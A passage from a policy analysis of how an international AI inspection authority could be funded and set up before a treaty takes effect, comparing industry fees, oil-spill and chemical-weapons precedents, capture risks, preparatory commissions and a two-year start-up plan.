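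The plan keeps Hassabis's funding but drops the federal supervisor. Unless Congress acts, developers could therefore refuse to join, or could leave over a fee or finding they disliked, and no public agency would check whether the fees were fair. Cooperation between rivals also raises antitrust questions. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that also lobby for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

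### What other inspected parties pay

| Charge | Who pays | How the charge is calculated | What it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fee on large online platforms | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The European Commission's costs, divided mainly by number of users; no company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income | About €45 million for 2023 and €58 million for 2024 |
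| EU fee on credit rating agencies | Registered agencies; the 2012 rules exempt those with revenue under €10 million | The supervisor's costs, divided by revenue | Roughly €10 million a year |
| World Health Organization (WHO) influenza contribution | Makers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests | A fixed total, divided according to sales of flu products | $28 million a year |
| International oil-spill fund | Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member state in a year | Expected claims and costs, divided by tonnes received | Varies with the number of spills |
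| Weapons inspections in Iraq | The Iraqi government | 0.8 per cent of oil revenue under the UN's oil-for-food programme | About $500 million from 1996 to 2003 |
| Checks on chemical weapons stocks | States that possess the weapons | The cost of inspecting their storage and destruction | A few million euros a year while large stocks remained |

The EU's fee on platforms is the closest precedent for an AI fee, because it falls on some of the same companies and pays for continuous supervision. It has two faults. Its cap depends on profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta, whose fee for 2023 was about €11 million, complained that this left profitable companies to pay for the others. TikTok also argued that the Commission had counted people twice if they used both a phone and a laptop.

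Meta and TikTok won their case against the fee decisions in the EU's General Court in September 2025 on a procedural point. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual decisions instead of a general legal act, as required. The court annulled the decisions but kept their effects in place for up to 12 months after its judgment became final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly. The Commission called this a purely formal correction. The companies got no immediate refund, and the court left the principle of charging them intact. An AI treaty should put the counting method in the same text as the fee, because companies will challenge whatever the treaty leaves to officials.

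The fee on credit rating agencies is simpler. Three companies (S&P, Moody's and Fitch) have most of the European market, so they pay most of the cost of oversight, and the small agencies pay little or nothing. A frontier AI fee would be about as concentrated.

The WHO's influenza contribution depends on goodwill more than the EU fees do. Health ministers created it in 2011 through a resolution that does not bind companies. Most manufacturers have paid because they rely on a WHO network of laboratories that tracks flu viruses and supplies samples for vaccines. The $28 million was set at half of the network's estimated running costs. AI developers need nothing comparable from an inspectorate. The authority could offer them a certificate that many countries accept in place of their own tests, but this would be useful only if those countries required tests.

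The oil-spill fund charges companies directly. Each member state reports which companies received oil and how much, the fund invoices those companies, and the state must make sure they pay. Some governments don't send their reports, so the fund cannot bill their companies. Its members agreed in 2008 that if a state was at least two reports behind, the fund would withhold compensation due to that state's public authorities. If a government failed to report its developers, an AI authority could similarly stop recognising their certificates.

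The Iraqi and chemical schemes charged governments for their own inspection. Iraq had no choice, because the Security Council controlled its oil revenue through a UN account. The inspectorate kept receiving this money even during the four years when Iraq admitted no inspectors. But the Council could never impose such a scheme on the United States or China, because each has a veto.

The chemical weapons rule seems fair because countries without weapons don't pay for inspectors to monitor the destruction of other countries' weapons. In practice, states argued over which costs they owed and often paid late, which contributed to the inspectorate's cash crisis in 2001. The income also fell as stockpiles shrank, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared weapons in 2023. A charge on a dangerous activity is a poor way to fund permanent staff, because it raises less money as inspectors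 succeed in reducing that activity.

### The rate that would raise $300 million

For any base, the rate is the budget divided by the size of the base.

| Base | Size of the base | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' revenue from AI | $200 billion a year (assumed) | 0.15 per cent |
| Data-centre investment | $725 billion | 0.04 per cent |
| Training compute | 10^28 operations a year (assumed) | $3 million per 10^26 operations |
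| Worldwide profit, at the EU's cap | $600 billion would be needed | 0.05 per cent |

Total revenue is the easiest base to measure, because listed companies publish audited accounts. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. AI revenue is harder to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their money from AI, but Google also uses its models to improve its search engine and sell advertising, and no accountant can say exactly how much of its revenue comes from them. Charging Google on its total revenue would avoid the need to estimate this, but Google would then pay mostly for businesses that the authority doesn't oversee.

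A workable definition of AI revenue would count subscriptions, sales of access to models, and computing sold to run the company's own models. A charge on that revenue would still collect little from a developer with a dangerous model and few customers, so each developer should also pay a minimum. If ten developers each paid a minimum of $5 million, the authority would need another $250 million, or 0.125 per cent of AI revenue.

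Data-centre investment is also easy to find in company accounts. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, according to a count by Tom's Hardware, though this includes some warehouses and offices. The rate would be tiny, but the charge would fall on whoever owns the buildings. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so they would pay only if their landlords raised the rent, while Amazon would also pay for data centres that serve shops and banks. Investment can also fall sharply in a bad year, even though the authority would still have the same number of models to inspect.

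Training compute looks like the fairest basis for the fee, since the largest training runs need the most oversight. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations would take 3,200 H100 chips a year, or about 28 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $56 million, so a $3 million fee would add about 5 per cent, which is enough to be noticeable. Some people would welcome a fee that discourages large runs.

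A fee on training compute would be the wrong way to fund an inspectorate. Inspectors need honest reports of training compute to verify any limit on it, and a fee would give developers another reason to under-report. Developers would also argue about whether to count failed runs, fine-tuning, and the computing used to generate training data. If the authority ordered a halt to training, it would also cut off its own income.

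The authority should also avoid basing its charges on profit. A fee set at the EU's cap would raise $300 million only if the companies' combined profits reached $600 billion, and a developer that spent all its earnings on its next model would pay nothing.

Whatever the charge is based on, member states should set the authority's budget first and use the formula only to divide it among the companies. If AI revenue then tripled, the rate would fall to 0.05 per cent and the budget would stay the same, so the authority would have no financial reason to want the industry to grow.

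### If the largest payer leaves

Suppose that five developers share the $200 billion in revenue and pay 0.15 per cent, with no minimum fee.

| Developer | AI revenue | Yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
| American company A | $70 billion | $105 million |
| American company B | $60 billion | $90 million |
| American company C | $40 billion | $60 million |
| Chinese company | $20 billion | $30 million |
| European company | $10 billion | $15 million |

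If company A stops paying, the authority loses $105 million, or 35 per cent of its income. The other four could make up the loss by paying 0.23 per cent of their revenue, which they would resent but could afford. If Washington forbids all three American companies to pay, the authority loses $255 million, or 85 per cent. The remaining two would have to pay 1 per cent of their revenue to make up the loss, and part of that money would fund inspections of American rivals that paid nothing.

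Fees would make the authority more dependent on the United States. If governments paid the whole budget on the UN scale, the US government could withhold 22 per cent of it. If governments and companies each paid half, it could stop $127.5 million in fees and $33 million in contributions, about 54 per cent of the total. Fees help when a government is merely slow to pay or short of money, but do harm when it wants to weaken the authority and can order its companies to stop paying.

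The oil-spill system has faced both parts of this problem. When Japan's companies received a large share of the oil, the 1992 convention temporarily capped any one country's share of contributions at 27.5 per cent. An older fund, set up in 1971, lost most of its contributors when states moved to the new convention. It remained responsible for past spills, and its managers feared that another spill would leave it with claims and few contributors to pay them.

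A cap of 27.5 per cent per country would limit American companies to $82.5 million in this example. The Chinese and European companies couldn't reasonably make up the difference, so governments would have to. Collecting each year's fee in advance would at least give the authority time to find other money.

### Whether payers capture the overseer

Many critics of industry funding say an overseer will go easy on the companies that pay its staff. FINRA's record partly supports them. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them than pay to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises in lawsuits over investments, found at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label.

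This shows that FINRA can be lenient, but not that the fees are the cause, since taxpayer-funded regulators can be lenient too. The consultants who counted the 13 firms earn money from disputes with brokers.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed rate from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment combined several changes, we can't tell how much each one mattered. But it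 suggests that inspectors can be much more honest when the companies they inspect no longer hire, pay and dismiss them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses, which often complain that it is too strict. Congress sets the commission's budget, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't retaliate by cutting it. The Food and Drug Administration also charges drug companies, but it negotiates the terms with them every five years, and since 1992 those terms have included target dates for decisions. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The deadlines negotiated along with the fees may have made the reviews worse.

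An AI authority should worry about that last case because Hassabis and other developers want reviews finished within about 30 days. Member states should set the deadlines and the budget without negotiating them with the companies. A developer should pay the same fee whether its model passes or fails, and should have no say in who inspects the model.

Sacks uses "regulatory capture" differently, arguing that Amodei's plan would create fixed costs that big developers can absorb and small ones can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). A fee based on revenue, with an exemption for companies that have no frontier model, would largely answer this objection to the fee, but it would not reduce the cost of complying with inspections. A start-up that trained a frontier model would still need staff to deal with inspectors. Even a $5 million minimum fee might hurt it, so the authority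 could defer payment until the company had sales.

### Gifts, credits and contracts

Developers already pay for some safety work, but on terms they can change. In 2023, several developers and philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million for research grants, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That amount would run the $300 million agency for about 12 days. Gifts can be useful for research that nobody else will fund, but donors decide whether to give again.

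Credits can be much larger. OpenAI and Anthropic offered a British biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for their models, according to UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*. That maximum is about three times AISI's yearly budget. TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony* reported that nobody had yet announced the terms. The face value overstates the gift, because a developer can run its own model for less than the list price. A laboratory can't pay salaries with credits or spend them on another developer's model. If it builds its research around them, it will be reluctant to offend the companies when the credits run out.

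Under a contract, the evaluator at least knows what it will be paid and for what. But the developer picks the evaluator and can pick another next time, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The White House accord is similar. Its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, so each company will choose its own auditor.

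METR's policy is not to take payment from developers for its evaluations. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, since no developer can cut METR's salaries after a bad report, but developers can still refuse it access next time. METR is funded mostly by donations, though it has accepted free access to models and compute credits. An international authority could also refuse voluntary payments from companies and still charge them a compulsory fee, because a company can't use money it owes by law as a reward.

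Unlike a fee, all these arrangements can start without a new law. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, on their drawback: "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." An authority may need credits to test closed models, but it shouldn't pay permanent staff from anything a developer can withdraw.

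### Who could lawfully collect the fee

An international body has no power to tax companies, so it needs a government to make any fee legally binding. There are three plausible ways to do that.

The first way to charge the companies is through a treaty like the one behind the oil-spill fund. Member states would report their developers' revenue, the authority would bill the companies, and national courts would enforce the bills. The money would never pass through a finance ministry, so a government couldn't quietly withhold it as it can its own contribution, though it could still refuse to enforce the bills.

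American law would probably allow a charge on these companies if Congress kept control of it. In 1989 the Supreme Court let a federal department set safety fees for pipeline companies within limits Congress had set. In 2025 it upheld a charge on telephone companies that a federal agency sets with the help of a private body's estimates. In both cases a federal agency had the final say. A rate set entirely by an international body would be easier to challenge in court, so Congress could write the formula and a maximum rate into the law and have a federal agency confirm each year's figure.

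Second, countries that buy AI could charge developers for access to their markets. The EU already charges American and Chinese platforms this way, and it could pass a similar fee on to an authority if EU law allowed. The sums are too small to drive a company away, and Company A in the example would be very unlikely to give up its European customers to save $105 million.

A company's government might object on its behalf, however. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services after Trump broke off trade talks over it. That October, governments were due to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, with the money going to an international fund. The United States threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and delegates voted to postpone the decision. An AI fee would raise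 far less than the shipping charge, but it would fall mainly on American companies.

The third way is for home governments to collect the fee from their own developers and pay it to the authority. This is the simplest option legally and the easiest for Washington or Beijing to accept. It also gives them the most control, since they could withhold the companies' money along with their own. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan gave African governments no say in an American body that would decide which models reached their markets. An international authority would give them votes, but those votes would count for much less if the authority could be paid only through Washington.

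## Working before the treaty is in force

A treaty takes effect only after enough of the governments that signed it have ratified it, often after a vote in parliament. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect four years and three months after it opened for signature. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in about three months of 2026. At that pace, an AI authority that waited as long as the convention did would miss about 17 updates before it opened.

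How long a treaty takes to enter into force depends partly on which countries, and how many, must ratify it. The chemical convention needed any 65 countries. The nuclear agency's statute needed 18, including at least three of five leading nuclear countries, and took effect within nine months. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty needs ratification by all 44 countries it names. Nine of them, including the United States, China, Russia and India, have not ratified it, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the body preparing for the treaty. An AI treaty could follow the nuclear agency's example and require several countries that have AI developers or make chips, without requiring any particular one. A rule that named the United States and China would let either country keep the treaty from taking effect.

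### What preparatory commissions had ready

Governments that sign a treaty can set up a preparatory commission by resolution, without waiting for ratification. This temporary body hires staff, writes procedures and buys equipment before the treaty takes effect.

| Preparing for | Duration | Money | Staff | Ready on opening day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear agency | 1956–1957 | UN loan; $624,000 budgeted for the commission and the 1957 conference | A small secretariat | A work programme and a first budget |
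| Seabed Authority | 1983–1994 | The UN's regular budget | Lent by the UN | Seven registered mining investors and draft rules |
| Chemical inspectorate | 1993–1997 | 146 million guilders in approved budgets (about €66 million) | 175, plus 148 trainee inspectors | A laboratory and about 15,000 items of equipment |
| Test-ban organisation | Since 1996 | $139.3 million in 2025 | 325 | Not yet open; 293 of 321 monitoring stations certified |

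The OPCW Preparatory Commission held its first session less than four weeks after the Chemical Weapons Convention was signed. Its *Final Report* (1997) describes a plan to work in two phases. In the first, a core staff of 123 would prepare for as long as necessary. The second would begin when the 65th state ratified the convention, which would release a second budget and another 106 posts. The convention would take effect 180 days after that ratification.

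The second phase could have begun as early as July 1994, but the ratification that triggered it did not come until 31 October 1996. Waiting for that ratification saved governments from paying inspectors before there was anything to inspect, but it made the final months of preparation rushed. The trainees started their course in January 1997, less than four months before the convention took effect, and 54 of the 229 posts were still empty in April. By then, 97 member states together owed 37 per cent of the second budget.

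The commission decided everything by consensus, so a single delegation could block a rule. It had bought its equipment by opening day, but its members had not agreed on the final list of what inspectors could use. An AI commission should settle technical questions by vote.

The test-ban commission has gone much further without a treaty in force. Its stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. The United States and China both host certified stations, and one in China joined the network in 2025. The data are officially for verifying compliance after the treaty takes effect (CTBTO, 2025), but governments already use them, including for tsunami warnings. But the commission cannot demand to inspect a suspected test site. Its inspectors can only practise, and the exercise planned for Namibia in 2026 would be their first large one since 2014.

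The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in debt to the UN, which had financed its preparatory commission and first conferences. The IAEA's *Establishment of the Working Capital Fund* (1957) provided for repaying that money. The commission had less than a year to plan the agency's finances, programme and staffing. The agency's board did not approve the first inspection rules until 1961.

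The commission that prepared for the Seabed Authority had 11 years to do its work, but much of its drafting became useless when governments rewrote the mining terms in 1994. An AI commission could waste years in the same way if it drafted detailed rules for an agreement that the states with the technology then refused to join. Ronald Reagan also withheld the American share of the Seabed commission's costs. The UN paid the new Authority's administrative costs until the end of 1997. *Ready to Regulate*, by Bosco, Jaeckel and Singh, reports that the Authority still had only 44 staff nearly three decades after the 1994 changes.

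### Legal cover before ratification

Under provisional application, states agree to follow a treaty, or parts of it, before it is in force. Unless the states agree otherwise, any of them can stop by announcing that it will not join the treaty. The International Energy Agency's founders signed its agreement in November 1974 and applied it at once, 14 months before it took effect. In 2013, under threat of American air strikes, Syria promised to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, and inspectors reached Damascus two weeks before the convention became binding on Syria.

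Breaking these promises can be expensive. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former owners of the oil company Yukos under an energy treaty that Russia had signed but never ratified. Before ratification, a government can apply only what its own law permits. An American president could start sharing incident reports, but would need Congress's approval to make developers admit inspectors. An AI treaty could therefore apply its articles on reporting and staff immunity first, and leave compulsory inspection until ratification.

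Interim agreements cover a particular site or task. Of the 89 countries due to host test-ban facilities, 50 have signed agreements or arrangements with the CTBTO, and 42 of these are in force. The agreements exempt the commission from taxes and customs duties, which helps when it has to ship spare parts to remote stations. A useful equivalent for AI would be an agreement between the commission, a developer and the developer's home government, with an attached export licence for named staff. Issuing the licence in advance would not prevent a later order blocking access, but the home government would have to revoke the licence openly.

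A host-country agreement lets the commission employ people, rent buildings and sign contracts. The Dutch government gave the chemical weapons commission a headquarters free of charge and covered its energy and maintenance. The commission also negotiated the permanent inspectorate's host agreement and asked the Dutch to apply it provisionally, so that the inspectorate would have legal protection from the day it opened.

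That protection includes immunity for staff, so that courts cannot try them for their official work, and for archives, so that police or litigants cannot seize records. Without it, a company suing a developer could ask a court for the commission's test results, and developers would be reluctant to share anything sensitive. The agreement should also cover rented servers, including those abroad. Estonia made such an arrangement with Luxembourg in 2017 for its government data. The commission's director should be able to waive immunity for an employee who steals a model.

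A host country can grant immunity only on its own territory. American law mostly limits immunity to international organisations in which the United States participates, although Congress has made exceptions, including one for the European Space Agency. A commission that the United States had not joined would need a similar exception before it could safely keep records at a developer's office in California.

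### A new commission or the existing institutes

National AI institutes already work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It has published no budget of its own.

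Its members have run three joint tests:

- In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download, three public tests. They met weekly to compare choices such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.
- The second, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)).
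- The third, published that July, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025)).

The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third test. All three tests were mainly meant to improve methods, and none checked whether an unreleased model was safe to launch. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide for outside evaluators, which covers subjects such as drawing out a model's abilities and making results comparable.

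Pooling the institutes' work is the faster way to start. They have staff and test software, and some have access to closed models. The network also includes the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, none of which signed the September call at its launch. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants governments to strengthen the institutes and link them to the UN's Scientific Panel (Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). But each institute answers to its own government, which can silence it or cut its funding. Most countries also don't belong to the network.

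A new commission could hire its own staff, sign contracts and admit countries that have no institute, but it would need months to acquire what the institutes already have. A former chief of staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, argues in IPS Journal that governments should first decide what an AI body has to do, then give it the expertise and budget to do it. She points to the International Energy Agency and to the Financial Action Task Force, which governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Both began inside or alongside the OECD, so they did not have to build an administration from nothing.

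The best start is probably a small commission that pays the institutes to do much of its early testing. The institutes would supply laboratories and engineers, and the commission would choose the tests, hold the secret test questions and publish the results. It could then replace the institutes' capacity with its own, starting with the work that governments are most likely to obstruct.

### An illustrative first 24 months

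If the commission averages 15 staff in its first year and 60 in its second, it would cost about $26 million over the two years, at AISI's cost of $343,000 per post. Another $10 million, which is a guess, would equip a small laboratory. Twelve founding governments could cover the total with $3 million each.

| Months | Step | What it depends on | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Founding resolution and seed money | Willing governments | The commission cannot start; the institutes continue alone |
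| 2–6 | Host agreement, applied provisionally | The resolution and a willing host | An existing international organisation employs the staff |
| 3–9 | First hires: director, lawyers, security chief, engineers | Seed money and a legal employer | The commission's own work stops |
| 6–12 | First access agreement with a developer | Lawyers, protected archives, the home government's consent | Testing continues on models with public weights |
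| 6–18 | Secure laboratory | Seed money, premises, security staff | The commission borrows an institute's laboratory or uses developers' machines |
| 9–12 | First joint evaluation, on a model with public weights | Engineers and at least two institutes | The teams repeat it, and other steps continue |
| 18–22 | Joint evaluation of an unreleased model | The access agreement, and a secure place to test | The commission publishes the reason and tries another developer |
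| 18–24 | First assessed budget | An agreed scale and approval by parliaments | Voluntary contributions pay for another year |

Only a failure to secure the seed money or make the first hires could stop the whole programme. The founders should therefore deposit the full $36 million at the start, since the commission could not offer two-year contracts on the basis of a pledge. The first joint evaluation uses a model with public weights so that no developer can delay it by refusing access.

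Setting up the laboratory is the step most likely to run late. The chemical weapons commission opened its laboratory 44 months after it was founded, and the European Commission got its enforcement powers before its test environments were ready. Borrowing a laboratory would keep the later evaluation on schedule. The assessed budget could come sooner. The chemical weapons commission had a scale of contributions on the agenda of its first session, and a smaller coalition could agree on its scale just as early and send the first bills once parliaments had approved them.

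### Starting without the United States or China

Critics can object that without the United States and China, which have most of the developers, a commission would have nothing to inspect. It could spend two years preparing for access that the two countries never grant, while governments claimed to have dealt with the problem. Access is fragile even between allies. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI had regained access to American models. Asked how long that would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

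One reply is that a new staff could already test Cohere's and Mistral's models, Chinese models with public weights, and whatever OpenAI and Anthropic submit under the Paris Call. This would give them real work, though it would not let them reliably check the most capable unreleased models.

An opening date can also bring in hesitant states. According to a declassified American account held by the National Security Archive, ratifications "began to flow in" as the nuclear agency's first General Conference approached, and 52 of the 80 signatories had ratified by the time it opened. The chemical convention reached the 65 ratifications it needed without the United States or China, but both ratified it four days before it took effect. Countries that stayed out would have faced limits on trade in some chemicals, and their citizens could not have become inspectors. An AI treaty could create similar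 pressure by restricting sales of uninspected models.

The chemical and test-ban precedents are weaker than they look, because the United States and China helped negotiate and signed both treaties, whereas neither has agreed even to explore an AI authority. Without them, hundreds of inspectors hired to verify limits on training would have few sites to visit. This is a strong objection to hiring the inspectors, but a much weaker one to spending $36 million on a body that can test public models, train evaluators and be ready if either government changes its mind after a serious incident.
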